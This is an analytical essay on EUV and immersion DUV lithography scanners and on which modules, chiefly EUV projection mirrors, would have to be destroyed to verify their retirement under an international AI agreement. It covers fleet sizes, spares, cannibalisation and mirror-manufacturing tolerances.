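# Which Parts of EUV and DUV Lithography Scanners Must Be Destroyed for a Verified Retirement

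## What a lithography scanner contains and what retiring one would mean

Photolithography is the step in chipmaking that puts the circuit pattern onto the silicon. A machine directs light onto a mask, or reticle, and an optical system projects a shrunken image of the pattern onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon with a light-sensitive coating. Etching then turns the image into physical lines. Chipmakers repeat this layer after layer, and one modern processor takes more than 80 lithography steps, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). The machine is called a scanner because a narrow band of light sweeps over the pattern while the reticle and wafer move in step.

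Two kinds of scanner matter for AI chips. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) and print the most advanced chips. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use longer wavelengths, and the best of them are immersion scanners, which put a film of water between the last lens and the wafer. The Dutch company ASML makes all EUV scanners and, according to the American Enterprise Institute, accounts for 90 per cent of immersion DUV shipments. Nikon of Japan makes most of the rest. An EUV scanner costs between $150 million and $400 million. It weighs 180 tons and contains about 100,000 components, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*.

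### The path of the light

An EUV scanner makes its light from molten tin. According to ZEISS's *The light behind the digital age*, the source fires 60,000 tin droplets a second into a vacuum chamber, where a high-power laser from the German firm TRUMPF hits each droplet twice. The first pulse makes the droplet expand, and the second heats it to around 220,000°C, creating a plasma that emits EUV light. A large curved mirror called the collector focuses this light on the entrance of the next module.

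Air and glass both absorb light of this wavelength, so the light travels the rest of the way through a vacuum, directed by mirrors. Each mirror has up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon and reflects at most about 70 per cent of the light that reaches it, so roughly 17 per cent remains after five reflections.

The illuminator, a module of 15,000 parts weighing 1.5 tons, evens out the light and directs it onto the reticle, which in an EUV machine is a mirror. The reflected light carries the pattern into the projection optics, the mirrors that shrink the image and project it onto the wafer. With their mountings, these mirrors have 20,000 parts and weigh 2 tons. Zeiss, the German optics company, is ASML's sole supplier for them. The wafer stage moves the wafer through the image below the optics, while the reticle stage moves the reticle above them. ASML designs the stages, and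 Zeiss supplies the mirror blocks, the rigid carriers that keep the reticle and wafer aligned.

An immersion DUV scanner has its modules in the same order, but the physics is simpler. An excimer laser, which is a pulsed gas laser, produces light at 193 nm. Glass transmits that wavelength, so the machine needs neither a vacuum nor a collector. The light passes through the illuminator, a transparent reticle, a column of lenses and then water to reach the wafer. Cymer, of San Diego, is one maker of these lasers. ASML bought it in 2013, mainly to speed up its work on EUV.

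| Module | EUV scanner | Immersion DUV scanner (ASML's) |
|---|---|---|
| Light source | Tin-plasma source (ASML), driven by a TRUMPF laser | Excimer laser (Cymer, or Gigaphoton of Japan) |
| Collector | Curved multilayer mirror (Zeiss) | None |
| Illuminator | Mirrors (Zeiss) | Lenses and mirrors (Zeiss) |
| Reticle stage | ASML, in vacuum | ASML |
| Projection optics | Mirrors (Zeiss) | Lenses, with water below the last one (Zeiss) |
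| Wafer stage | ASML, in vacuum | ASML |

The rest of the machine consists of frames, pumps, cooling, sensors, control electronics and software. Some of the sensors are important because the stages can place a wafer only as accurately as the sensors can measure its position.

### How fine a pattern each machine can print

A single formula governs the smallest feature a scanner can print in one exposure:

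feature size = k1 × wavelength / NA

Feature size here means half the centre-to-centre distance between neighbouring lines in an evenly spaced row. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. It equals the refractive index of whatever lies above the wafer times the sine of the cone's half-angle, so it cannot exceed 1 in air or vacuum. Water has an index of about 1.44 at this wavelength, which lets ASML's immersion scanners reach their stated NA of 1.35. The factor k1 covers everything else, including how the light strikes the reticle, the design of the reticle's pattern, and the quality of the coating. For a single exposure of evenly spaced lines, k1 cannot fall below 0.25, and values around 0.3 are realistic in a factory.

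With such values the three machine types come out as follows:

- Immersion DUV: 0.27 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 39 nm
- EUV with an NA of 0.33 (low-NA): 0.32 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 13 nm
- EUV with an NA of 0.55 (high-NA): 0.32 × 13.5 nm / 0.55 ≈ 8 nm

These figures match the makers' own. Zeiss gives 13 nm as the finest structure EUV produces today, and WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) gives 38 nm for the NXT:1980i, the most common immersion scanner in China.

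Chipmakers can still use DUV machines to make AI chips despite this resolution limit, through multipatterning, which splits one dense pattern into several sparse ones. "7 nm" is the name of a chip generation, not a measurement. The tightest metal wires on the first 7 nm chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced processors, are about 40 nm apart, centre to centre, while one immersion exposure can manage about 76 nm. In one version of multipatterning, the chipmaker prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, and prints the missing lines in between, which halves the spacing to 38 nm. In another, the chipmaker coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and strips the line away, leaving two thin walls in its place. Doing this twice reduces the spacing to 19 nm. When a pattern is split across separate exposures, any error in aligning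 them becomes an error in the circuit, so overlay, the accuracy with which one printed layer lines up with another, matters as much as resolution. WinFuture gives an overlay of 2.5 nm for the NXT:1980i.

Making advanced chips with DUV instead of EUV is expensive. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that a Chinese factory spends one and a half to two times as many scanner hours on each wafer as TSMC does with EUV. It also cites estimates that the 5 nm process at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's and that as few as a fifth of the chips are usable. Even so, SMIC was selling 7 nm chips in 2022 without owning a working EUV scanner, and TSMC also reached 7 nm with DUV, as HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* points out.

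Sources disagree about how much further DUV can go. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* holds that China cannot effectively go below 7 nm without EUV. HotHardware notes that SMIC has already used DUV to make chips with a smaller gate pitch (the spacing between neighbouring transistors' gates) than Intel's newest process. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because "effectively" refers to cost and yield, and a state that wants the chips badly enough can accept higher costs and lower yields. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the 90 or so immersion scanners Chinese firms bought in 2024 could support several million 7 nm-class wafers. That estimate assumes a theoretical maximum of 2.4 million exposures per machine per year, which no real machine reaches, but even a small fraction of those wafers would yield a large number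 of AI chips. An agreement that retired every EUV scanner but left the immersion scanners in place would make AI chips more expensive and somewhat worse, but would not stop their production.

### Why an agreement on AI might reach as far as scanners

States that want to limit AI development have to limit something they can check. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that deals depend on verification, because without it states can miss agreements that all of them would prefer, as in the prisoner's dilemma. They build their proposals around chips because chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than data and algorithms, the other two main inputs to AI. They also judge that nobody can yet verify rules about what data centres compute, though a few years of serious effort could change that. In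 the meantime, the supply of new chips is an obvious thing to consider limiting.

Only a few companies provide that supply. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement mechanisms, counts three makers of high-bandwidth memory, one dominant maker of advanced logic chips and one maker of EUV scanners, and concludes that this concentration makes monitoring production feasible. VerWey writes in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* that all of the most advanced AI chips contain parts printed with EUV. However, retiring scanners would not affect existing chips, which will keep working for years.

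Published proposals for chipmaking equipment mostly involve monitoring it and restricting its sale. Article VI of the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have a central technical body monitor chip factories, and would bar parties from selling or transferring equipment for making AI chips unless that body authorised and tracked the transfer. Transfers to states outside the agreement would face a presumption of denial. *How to Catch a GPU* proposes the same presumption and suggests that tracking equipment alongside chips would strengthen controls on factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists human inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits as ways to check a factory's activity.

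The same debate has reached the Dutch press. In July 2026 the newspaper *De Volkskrant* carried a proposal by Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten that only organisations developing AI safely and under democratic control should be able to buy ASML's most advanced scanners. Van Gerven (2026) replied in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports* that only international agreements can put meaningful limits on AI. Both sides were arguing about exports, which are a separate problem from the machines already in factories.

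*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that shared export controls are hard to maintain once a country decides to break the agreement. Monitoring has the same weakness, because an inspected scanner still works and its owner can use it to print anything once the inspectors leave. Destruction is the obvious remedy. Arms-control treaties often include an elimination protocol, an agreed procedure for making a weapon unusable while witnesses watch. No such protocol appears to exist for lithography scanners, either in force or in draft.

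### What counts as retired

The industry usually calls a scanner retired when it has left service, even if it could return. Chipmakers trade old machines, and ASML (2026) reported selling 27 used lithography systems in 2025 and 38 in 2024. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* gives a reuse rate of 90 per cent for parts returned from customers and from its own factories. A scanner that has stopped printing can still supply working modules for other scanners.

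Switching a machine off is weaker still, because it leaves every mirror and stage intact. The OECD's *ASML Can Remotely Disable EUV Lithography to Cripple TSMC* (2024) summarises a Bloomberg report that ASML assured the Dutch government it could remotely shut down TSMC's EUV scanners if China invaded Taiwan. Such a shutdown might be useful in an emergency, but the other parties would have to trust whoever controls it.

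For the purposes of an agreement, retiring a scanner has to mean permanently removing it from use in a way that the other parties accept as irreversible. No retirement is strictly irreversible, since people built these machines once and could build them again. The parties can instead ask how long undoing a retirement would take and whether they would notice it.

A state could undo a retirement in two ways. In a secret rebuild, it stays in the agreement and returns scanners to use without the other parties noticing. It has to find the missing modules in hidden stock, buy them through front companies or make them in a concealed workshop, and it cannot openly ask the original supplier for help. In an open rebuild, it leaves the agreement publicly and repairs its scanners or makes new ones with every resource it has. It no longer needs to hide the work, but speed matters because the other parties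 will respond while it rebuilds.

Destroying a module can hinder a secret rebuild much more than an open one. Suppose a state destroys a module that only one company in the world makes. Rebuilding it in secret is very hard as long as inspectors are watching that company. But if the company is on the state's own territory, rebuilding it openly may take little more than an order and a wait of some months.

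### How many machines there are

The EUV fleet is small and unusually well documented. An ASML presentation obtained by Bloomberg in June 2026 and described by Tom's Hardware lists 314 EUV systems in operation worldwide and 26 retired, with none in China. The operating machines continuously send data to ASML. In *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, Huang (2026) counted only ten high-NA systems running at four customers in September, with three more being shipped or installed.

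The fleet is also growing quickly. ASML's *Financial performance* records 48 EUV systems sold in 2025, four of them high-NA. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, ASML (2026) put that year's capacity at around 65 low-NA machines and planned to increase capacity by 30 per cent for 2027. At 65 machines a year, the fleet grows by about a fifth annually, so two years of negotiation would leave noticeably more scanners to retire.

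Immersion DUV scanners are harder to count, and there seems to be no public figure for the world fleet. ASML had shipped more than 180 immersion systems by early 2010, sold 129 in 2024 and, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines*, sold about 130 in 2025. If it averaged only 60 a year in between, the total would be near 1,300 by the end of 2025, before adding Nikon's machines or subtracting scrapped ones. That is a rough guess, but the true figure is very probably above a thousand. There are better numbers for China, where about 343 immersion scanners have been delivered since 2012, 270 of them the NXT:1980i, according to a Centre for Technology & Statecraft analysis reported by WinFuture. It is unclear how many still run. China has also begun to make its own, with about five planned for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027, according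 to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

Retiring even part of these fleets would mean dealing with hundreds of machines, each the size of a room or larger. If the parties scrapped every machine whole, inspectors would have to watch all of the destruction, though much of the scrap would be frames, pumps and cabling that any industrial country can buy again. Spare modules in warehouses would also survive, and the parties would still have to decide which of those to find and destroy. Destroying too little is worse, because the owner can replace the missing parts and resume printing. The parties therefore need to know which parts must be destroyed if the rest of the scanner is left intact.

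## How to measure how hard a part is to replace

Armies face a version of this problem when they abandon equipment and lack the time to wreck all of it. Under a US Army vehicle manual, soldiers must destroy every essential part, including spares, and start with the parts "most difficult to replace" if time is short. An agreement on scanners would need a higher standard. The Army only has to prevent the enemy from repairing the vehicle in the combat zone, but a retired scanner has to stay unusable for years, even if a state with factories tries to repair it. The parts to destroy are therefore different. Under the US Army's *TM 9-4910-387-14-1*, a manual for a piece of testing equipment, soldiers smash the motors, pumps, mounting rails and controls in about 15 minutes, but an industrial state could buy most of those parts again.

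The US Department of Defense has a more useful idea in its rules for disposing of military equipment. It defines "key points" as parts that nobody can feasibly restore once they are destroyed and that are needed to restore the larger assembly. Vacuum pumps are not key points because, although a scanner can't be restored without them, a destroyed pump can feasibly be restored.

The natural way to quantify "feasibly" is by replacement time, the time from losing a module to having a working substitute installed. It depends on which state is replacing the module and how it gets the part. A supplier state, one whose firms already make the module, may need months where a newcomer needs many years. Five measures help to estimate replacement time and judge how far to trust the estimate: how long the module takes to make, how many independent makers there are, how many spares are in circulation, whether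 the module wears out in normal use, and whether other parties would notice someone making it in secret.

### Time to make one and number of makers

For an established maker, most of the time needed to make a module is spent on the production line. Zeiss spends months machining each mirror for a high-NA scanner, according to ZEISS's *High-NA-EUV lithography*. Extra money does not speed this up much. Van Gerven (2026) writes in *Zeiss dismisses bottleneck concerns* that EUV mirror production is hard to scale, and Zeiss has held up scanner output before, first when chipmakers adopted EUV for mass production and again during the pandemic chip boom. James (2026) reported in *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* that the first new building in Zeiss's Oberkochen expansion opened four years after the groundbreaking.

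Buyers also have to wait for delivery. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) describes a shortfall even after ASML's planned expansion. This wait matters less for a supplier state, which could order the firm on its territory to serve it first.

A newcomer must build the tools needed to make the part before it can make the part itself. When Zeiss began work on high-NA mirrors, no instrument could measure them accurately enough, so Zeiss and ASML had to develop one, a vacuum chamber that has more than 100,000 parts and weighs over 150 tons. Zeiss says the whole high-NA effort took more than 20 years of research and development. A newcomer would probably need less time, since it would know that the design works and might have a sample to study, but it would still need something like that chamber. An estimate for a newcomer therefore needs both the start-up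 time before the first good module and the yearly output afterwards.

The number of makers shows how many firms inspectors would have to watch and how many a buyer could approach. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) takes a similar approach to export controls, using "chokepoints" for inputs that advanced chipmaking needs and that, for now, only the United States and its allies supply. That definition suits a policy aimed at China better than an agreement under which the supplier states would also retire scanners, since the optics, for example, are not a chokepoint for Germany.

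A low count of makers can also mislead, because it may reflect a small market rather than a difficult part. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* gives the example of wafer handlers, the machines that move wafers around a factory. Japan had 88 per cent of that market in data from about 2021, yet the technology is fairly simple and five other countries also made them. A count of current sellers misses firms that could make a part but do not sell it. ASML's *Strategic report* describes much of the company's purchasing as "single sourcing, dual competence", which presumably means buying from one supplier while a second keeps the necessary skills. Makers have to be independent of each other to count separately, so two laser firms that rely on the same crystal grower count as closer to one maker than two.

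### Spares in circulation

A state that already has a spare part does not need to make one. ASML meets more than 99 per cent of requests for parts within 24 hours and keeps stock close to its customers' machines, according to ASML's *Customer support*. That figure counts requests, so it mostly reflects the parts that fail most often and is a poor guide to how many complete projection optics are in warehouses.

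Old scanners are another source of replacement parts. *Revitalization through refurbishment* (Powers, 2023) reports that about 95 per cent of the lithography systems ASML sold over 30 years were still in use in 2023, and that more than 5,000 machines were running at the end of 2022. ASML's *Circular economy* says the company also buys back idle scanners and harvests parts from decommissioned ones. ASML takes good modules out of discontinued machines and rebuilds them into working ones, a strategy that Circle Economy, an organisation that promotes reuse, calls "organ donation". By January 2025 ASML had refurbished and resold more than 500 systems, according to Data Center Dynamics' *ASML plans new reuse and repair center in Beijing*. All the scanners it had refurbished by late 2023 were DUV machines, though Powers notes that ASML designed its EUV systems to be refurbished too.

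An inventory that lists spares only by scanner model would miss some of them. One of ASML's design rules, printed in the Dutch engineering magazine Mikroniek (2023), requires a way to convert older hardware into a configuration customers want, or to harvest parts from it. A module for an obsolete scanner may therefore be a spare for a current one. Inspectors would have to find out which modules the owner could adapt, as well as which already fit.

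### Parts that wear out

Destroying the existing copies of a part that wears out achieves little, even though the scanner stops without it. Because the part needs regular replacement, users already hold spares, makers have production lines running, and repairers know how to restore worn copies.

ASML designs its scanners so that parts can be replaced. Technicians can replace a worn module as a single unit, according to Middleton (2023) in *Seven ways that ASML is making re-use an everyday mantra*. ASML's slides on one EUV model, the NXE:3400C, list a collector swap time of less than eight hours. Repair is also a large business. ASML saved €781 million in 2022 by reusing service parts. For two of its products, the supplier Plansee delivers more refurbished units than new ones, according to its article *A strong drive for sustainability with ASML*.

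The repair work is also spreading. In 2023 ASML had local repair centres in the Netherlands, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and China, and Middleton reported a goal of repairing 10 per cent of serviced parts locally by 2025. ASML (2025) now ties part of its executives' bonuses for 2026 to 2028 to a local share of 50 to 70 per cent. A state with a repair centre on its territory has people who know how a part fails and equipment to test it, which would shorten the start-up time if the state decided to make the part itself.

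Cutting off the supply of parts that wear out eventually stops a scanner, but how long that takes depends on how many scanners share the stock. Suppose a part lasts one year and a state has hidden 30 spares. Ten rebuilt scanners would use them up in three years, but two could run for 15. Supply controls are therefore a useful addition against a large rebuild but do little against a small one.

Long-lasting modules are better targets for destruction. If a module normally lasts as long as the scanner, users have little reason to stock spares and nobody needs a large repair line. The number of copies is then not much higher than the number of scanners ever built, and most are inside machines that inspectors can find.

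### Whether secret production would be visible

Zeiss's semiconductor division has more than 9,000 employees, about 2,000 of whom work on high-NA EUV, and a network of around 1,200 companies. Nobody could hide an operation of that size, but a state trying to rebuild a few scanners would not need one so large. A secret workshop could work slowly, discard most of what it made and ignore cost.

The buildings might not reveal a workshop either. Zeiss's measuring chamber is five metres by ten, so it would fit inside an ordinary industrial hall, where it couldn't be seen from above. Purchases and people are more promising evidence, because a workshop would need unusual materials, precision machine tools and specialists whose absence from their previous jobs someone might notice. A module is easier to police when making it takes many such inputs and few of them have other uses. Repairing a damaged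 module may take far fewer inputs, so the damage has to be severe enough to make repair as hard as building a new one.

### Why price is a poor guide

Price is an unreliable measure of how hard a module is to replace, because it partly reflects things unrelated to that difficulty. An expensive module may contain a lot of costly material and labour that many firms could supply. It may also be well stocked, since ASML puts the cost of an idle scanner at up to thousands of euros a minute. At €2,000 a minute, one idle day costs nearly €3 million, so a factory can justify keeping a very expensive spare if it saves a few days of waiting.

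The price of a working module also depends on its history. Circle Economy reports that ASML sells its rebuilt machines at 60 per cent off the original price. These machines can still print chips, and their optics are just as hard to manufacture.

Governments often lack things that money cannot quickly buy. In 2021, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that China's chip-equipment firms probably had more funding available than they could use efficiently. A module's list price may not apply in a secret rebuild, because a sole supplier under inspection cannot sell the module to a violator at any price.

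### The scarcest module sets the number

A scanner needs one of every essential module, so the number a state can restore depends on whichever module it has fewest of. For each module, the state can draw on three sources: copies that survived in the retired scanners, spares it has hidden, and new copies it makes in secret. By time T after the retirement,

scanners restored = the smallest, over all modules, of:
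surviving copies + hidden spares + secret output per year × (T − start-up time)

The term in brackets counts as zero until the start-up time has passed. Secret purchases count as hidden spares if the state makes them once and as output if it keeps making them.

This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. There are 100 retired scanners, and T is 5 years. The state has 2 hidden sets of optics and would need 6 years before it could make its own. It also has 20 hidden light sources and could make 5 a year after a 2-year start-up. If the parties leave a module intact, 100 copies of it survive.

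- Destroying only the optics: 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 scanners return.
- Destroying only the light sources: 0 + 20 + 5 × (5 − 2) = 35 scanners return.

If both the optics and the light sources in every machine were destroyed, the state could still restore 2 scanners, because optics remain the scarcer module. On these figures, destroying the light sources as well adds nothing, but it protects against the figures being wrong. If the state had hidden 60 sets of optics, it could restore 60 scanners if the light sources were left intact, but only 35 if they were destroyed.

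The rule also implies that inspectors should look hardest for hidden optics, because until year 6 every extra hidden set means one extra scanner. A hidden light source makes no difference if the optics are gone. An error in the start-up time can also matter. If the state could make optics after 3 years instead of 6, at 4 sets a year, 10 scanners would return by year 5.

The answer also depends on T. With the original 6-year start-up and an output of 4 sets a year, the state would have 18 sets of optics by year 10.

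The same formula works for an open rebuild, but the inputs change because the state can use its declared spares and any maker on its territory. If that maker could start deliveries after six months and supply 40 sets of optics a year, the state would have 62 sets within two years, including its 2 spares. Destroying the optics would delay an open rebuild by a year or two, compared with well over five years for a secret one.

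### Taking the same module from every machine

If the parties destroy the optics in 50 of the 100 scanners and the wafer stages in the other 50, the owner can still assemble 50 working scanners without using any hidden spares. An inspector would find an essential module destroyed in every machine, but 50 sets of optics, 50 sets of stages and 100 of everything else would survive. Destroying the optics in all 100 scanners also destroys 100 modules, but it leaves the owner with only the 2 hidden sets of optics.

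Spreading the destruction across more types of module lets more scanners return to service. If the parties choose four modules and destroy a different one in each quarter of a 100-scanner fleet, each module survives in 75 machines, and the owner can combine the surviving modules into 75 working scanners.

Armies call this cannibalisation and plan against it. *Crew Drill for Half-Track Vehicles*, an older US Army field manual, requires crews to destroy the same essential parts on all similar vehicles so that the enemy cannot build one complete vehicle from several damaged ones. The danger is greater with scanners because ASML designs them in exchangeable modules and already rebuilds them this way commercially.

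All parties therefore need to use the same list of parts to destroy. If each factory or state could choose its own, two of them could destroy different parts and later combine what was left. The list also has to cover every model whose modules are interchangeable. Scanners that stay in lawful use are less of a concern, since moving a module from a working scanner to a retired one restores one machine by stopping another. Their spare modules are a greater concern because they can restore retired scanners without stopping any working ones.

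The same arithmetic applies inside a module. Projection optics contain several mirrors. If inspectors broke one mirror in half of the sets and a different mirror in the other half, the owner might be able to combine the intact mirrors into half the original number of complete sets. Whether that would work depends on how closely the makers match the mirrors in a set to each other.

### What the rule leaves out

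Real modules are less interchangeable than the rule assumes. Makers may adjust parts to suit their neighbours, and a rebuilt scanner needs alignment and calibration before it prints accurately. ASML introduced the PAS 5500 scanner in the early 1990s and wants to keep it running until at least 2035. It has had to recover documentation, reverse-engineer components and test extensively so that old and new parts work together, partly because experienced engineers have retired. If the original manufacturer has to do this, a state rebuilding scanners in secret should expect delays and some failures, though its machines would be much newer.

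Skilled staff are a further constraint. ASML has around 10,000 customer-support staff and warns that engineers with the right expertise are scarce and typically not available from other industries. Even moving a scanner to another site involves trained installers and special tooling. According to CSET, a firm building new equipment needs tacit know-how and years of testing with a chip factory, as well as components. A state restoring scanners it used to run starts from a better position than such a firm, because it has a proven design and ASML trains customers' engineers to troubleshoot and maintain the machines.

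The rule can partly account for this if assembly counts as one more module. Suppose a secret team needs a year to organise and can then rebuild 4 scanners a year. It could finish 16 by year 5, so the total in the light-source example would fall from 35 scanners to 16. The total in the optics example would stay at 2.

These frictions all make the true number lower than the one the rule gives, while undiscovered spares and underestimated workshops make it higher. The parties can search for spares and workshops, but they have no comparable way to confirm that engineers have forgotten how to align a scanner or that nobody kept a copy of its control software. It would be safer to choose the modules as if assembly were easy and treat any difficulty the owner has as a bonus.

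## The projection mirrors of EUV scanners

A state that lost its projection optics could hardly buy more in secret while inspectors were watching Zeiss, so it would have to learn to make them itself. How long that took would depend mainly on how quickly it learned to shape the mirrors accurately. A low-NA set has six curved mirrors, the largest around 450 mm across, and each surface has to match its design to about a quarter of the width of an atom. The materials are not especially rare, and Zeiss has published the outline of the design.

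### How Zeiss makes a mirror

A mirror starts as a block of glass or glass-ceramic that hardly expands when it warms up. Van Kampen's *EUV optics lifetime* (2016), a talk from ASML's research department, lists ULE and Zerodur as typical materials. Low expansion matters because the finished mirror absorbs about 30 per cent of the light that hits it, which warms it. Ordinary optical glass expands by about seven millionths of its length per degree, so warming a 50 mm thickness of it by a thousandth of a degree would raise the surface by 0.35 nm, several times the error allowed for one mirror. Telescope makers also use both materials, so an order for a block of either would not by itself reveal a secret workshop.

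*High NA EUV optics preparing lithography for the next big step* (Gräupner, Kürz and colleagues, 2021) lists the next steps as grinding, polishing and ion-beam figuring, in that order. Grinding cuts the rough curve. The curve is aspheric, meaning it is not part of a sphere, so a large rigid tool cannot fit it everywhere. A computer-controlled machine therefore moves a small polishing tool across the surface and spends longer where the glass is too high. For the last corrections, technicians put the mirror in a vacuum and aim an ion beam at the high spots, which removes atoms without a tool touching the glass.

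Between passes, Zeiss measures the whole surface, compares it with the design and works out where to remove material next. It repeats this loop many times, according to *Optics for EUV Lithography* (Migura, 2019). In June 2021, the surface error of the high-NA mirrors was below 0.5 nm and the goal was about 0.02 nm, according to *High NA EUV optics* (Wischmeier, Graeupner and colleagues, 2021). If each pass halved the error, reaching that goal would take about five more passes.

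The measuring instrument is an interferometer, which reflects laser light off the mirror and combines it with light from a reference. Where the two waves are out of step, the surface is too high or too low. With an ordinary red laser, the pattern repeats for every 316 nm of height, so detecting an error of 0.05 nm requires reading the pattern to about 1/6,000 of a repeat. Warming one metre of air by a thousandth of a degree changes the light's path length by about 1 nm. Air would therefore spoil the reading, which is a good reason to measure in a vacuum chamber. A heavy mirror also sags under its own weight, and technicians have to distinguish this sag from polishing errors.

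Zeiss then coats the mirror with layers of silicon and molybdenum only a few atoms thick, according to its *High-NA-EUV* (2024). Every boundary between layers reflects a little light, and the reflections reinforce each other if a pair of layers is about half a wavelength thick, or roughly 7 nm. Migura gives a tolerance of 0.2 per cent for both the thickness of the layers, which is about 0.014 nm per pair, and their evenness across the mirror. Even an error this small affects the mirror's shape. A stack of 50 pairs is about 350 nm thick, so a coating 0.2 per cent thicker at the edge than in the middle would raise the edge by 0.7 nm. Zeiss presumably polishes the glass to allow for this or corrects it during alignment.

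A reflectometer then measures how much EUV light each part of the mirror reflects. *Past, Present and Future ZEISS EUV Optics* (Bihr, Gräupner et al., 2022) reports that a reflectometer large enough for high-NA mirrors was working by June 2022.

At this point the mirror is only a piece of coated glass. Staff glue it to its mount, build it into a module, test how the module moves and install it in a frame. A second frame carries sensors and interferometers. Finally, staff align the complete set of mirrors and check it with EUV light. In a high-NA set, the controls must hold each mirror's tilt to within 0.1 nanoradian, according to Gräupner and colleagues. A tilt of that size moves the reflected light by 0.2 nm at one metre.

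Zeiss polishes each mirror towards a design shape, so an owner could probably combine intact mirrors from two damaged sets of the same model into a working one. The owner would have to realign the mirrors. A chip factory is unlikely to have the equipment for that, but a state that planned ahead might. It would be safer for the parties to assume that mixed sets can work and to destroy the same mirrors in every set.

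### How accurate the surfaces have to be

Perfect optics would bring the light to each point of the image as a spherical wave. The wavefront error is the typical distance between the real wave and that ideal one, calculated as the square root of the average squared deviation (root mean square, or rms). If the whole set of mirrors is allowed a wavefront error of one fiftieth of the wavelength, which is 13.5 / 50 = 0.27 nm, the error takes about 1.6 per cent of the light away from the centre of each image point. At one fourteenth of the wavelength, a traditional limit for good telescopes, the loss would be about 20 per cent.

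To divide the 0.27 nm among six mirrors, call the surface error of each mirror s. Light travels down into a dent and back out again, so a dent of depth s lengthens its path by 2s. The errors of different mirrors are independent and partly cancel, so their squares add up:

0.27² = 6 × (2s)²
s = 0.27 / (2 × √6) ≈ 0.055 nm

That is 55 picometres (pm, trillionths of a metre), while a silicon atom is about 210 pm across. A surface made of atoms can be this accurate because the number describes the average height of patches that contain many atoms. If the six errors were all in the same direction, the allowance would shrink to 22 pm.

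Migura gives Zeiss's figures for four generations of EUV optics, grouping mirror errors by width. Broad errors distort the image, narrower ones scatter stray light across it, and the finest roughness keeps some light from reaching the image at all.

| Optics | NA | Broad shape error (pm rms) | Medium roughness (pm rms) | Fine roughness (pm rms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MET, a small test tool | 0.30 | 350 | 250 | 300 |
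| ADT, the first demonstration scanner | 0.25 | 250 | 200 | 250 |
| NXE:3100, a development scanner | 0.25 | 140 | 130 | 150 |
| NXE:3300 and NXE:3400 | 0.33 | under 50 | under 80 | under 100 |

The mirrors of the NXE:3300 and NXE:3400, the first models with today's low-NA aperture, agree well with the calculation. Six mirrors with a surface error of 50 pm each would produce a wavefront error of about 0.245 nm.

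The row above them, for mirrors with errors of 140 pm, may matter more to an agreement. Six such mirrors give a wavefront error of about 0.69 nm, or one twentieth of the wavelength, which is poor by current standards. Yet *Status and outlook of EUV optics at ZEISS* (Kaumanns, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) reports that optics with this aperture could print lines 27 nm wide. Immersion DUV manages about 39 nm in one exposure. A secret workshop could therefore accept nearly three times the surface error of the mirrors Zeiss makes today, plus more stray light and more faulty chips, and still have a useful scanner.

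High-NA mirrors have even tighter requirements, though Zeiss's published figures vary. Wischmeier and colleagues put the required shape error at about 20 pm and Gräupner and colleagues at under 30 pm, while Kaumanns and colleagues give a looser limit of 100 pm for "surface figure control", which may refer to a different measure. Early roughness measurements on a polished high-NA mirror were between 42 and 61 pm, but they covered only a few sample spots, so they do not show that the whole surface was equally smooth.

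### What the mirrors cost in light

If each mirror reflects 70 per cent of the light, six projection mirrors pass on 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent, of what reaches the first. According to van Kampen, a scanner has around ten mirrors including those in the illuminator, and ten would pass on 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3 per cent. Small differences in the coating compound with each reflection. Zeiss specified a reflectivity above 67 per cent for its low-NA mirrors, and ten mirrors at exactly 67 per cent would deliver about a third less light than ten at 70 per cent.

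Someone making mirrors in secret could accept a mediocre coating. A scanner with ten mirrors that each reflect 60 per cent of the light would get about a fifth of the usual light and expose wafers about a fifth as fast. That would ruin a commercial factory but not a small military programme. Even a mediocre coating needs good control of thickness, though, because the layers must reflect the same wavelength on every mirror. A badly shaped mirror blurs the image, and a longer exposure does not sharpen it.

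### Low-NA and high-NA optics compared

| | Low-NA | High-NA |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in the projection optics | 20,000 | more than 40,000 |
| Weight of the projection optics | 2 tons | about 12 tons |
| Parts in the illuminator | 15,000 | more than 25,000 |
| Weight of the illuminator | 1.5 tons | about 6 tons |
| Optical systems shipped to ASML by June 2024 | more than 280 | 5 |

A high-NA mirror weighs several hundred kilograms, about ten times as much as a low-NA one, according to James. Low-NA mirrors may well take less time to machine, but they go through the same steps.

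Low-NA and high-NA optics are not interchangeable. Low-NA optics shrink the pattern by a factor of four in both directions. High-NA optics shrink it by four in one direction and eight in the other, so they need differently drawn reticles, and they are also too large to fit in a low-NA scanner. Swaps between low-NA models are harder to rule out. Zeiss has improved the optics several times since the NXE:3300, mainly to reduce distortion and withstand stronger light, but an older set might still work in a newer scanner at reduced power. An inventory should treat all low-NA sets as possible spares for each other until ASML demonstrates otherwise.

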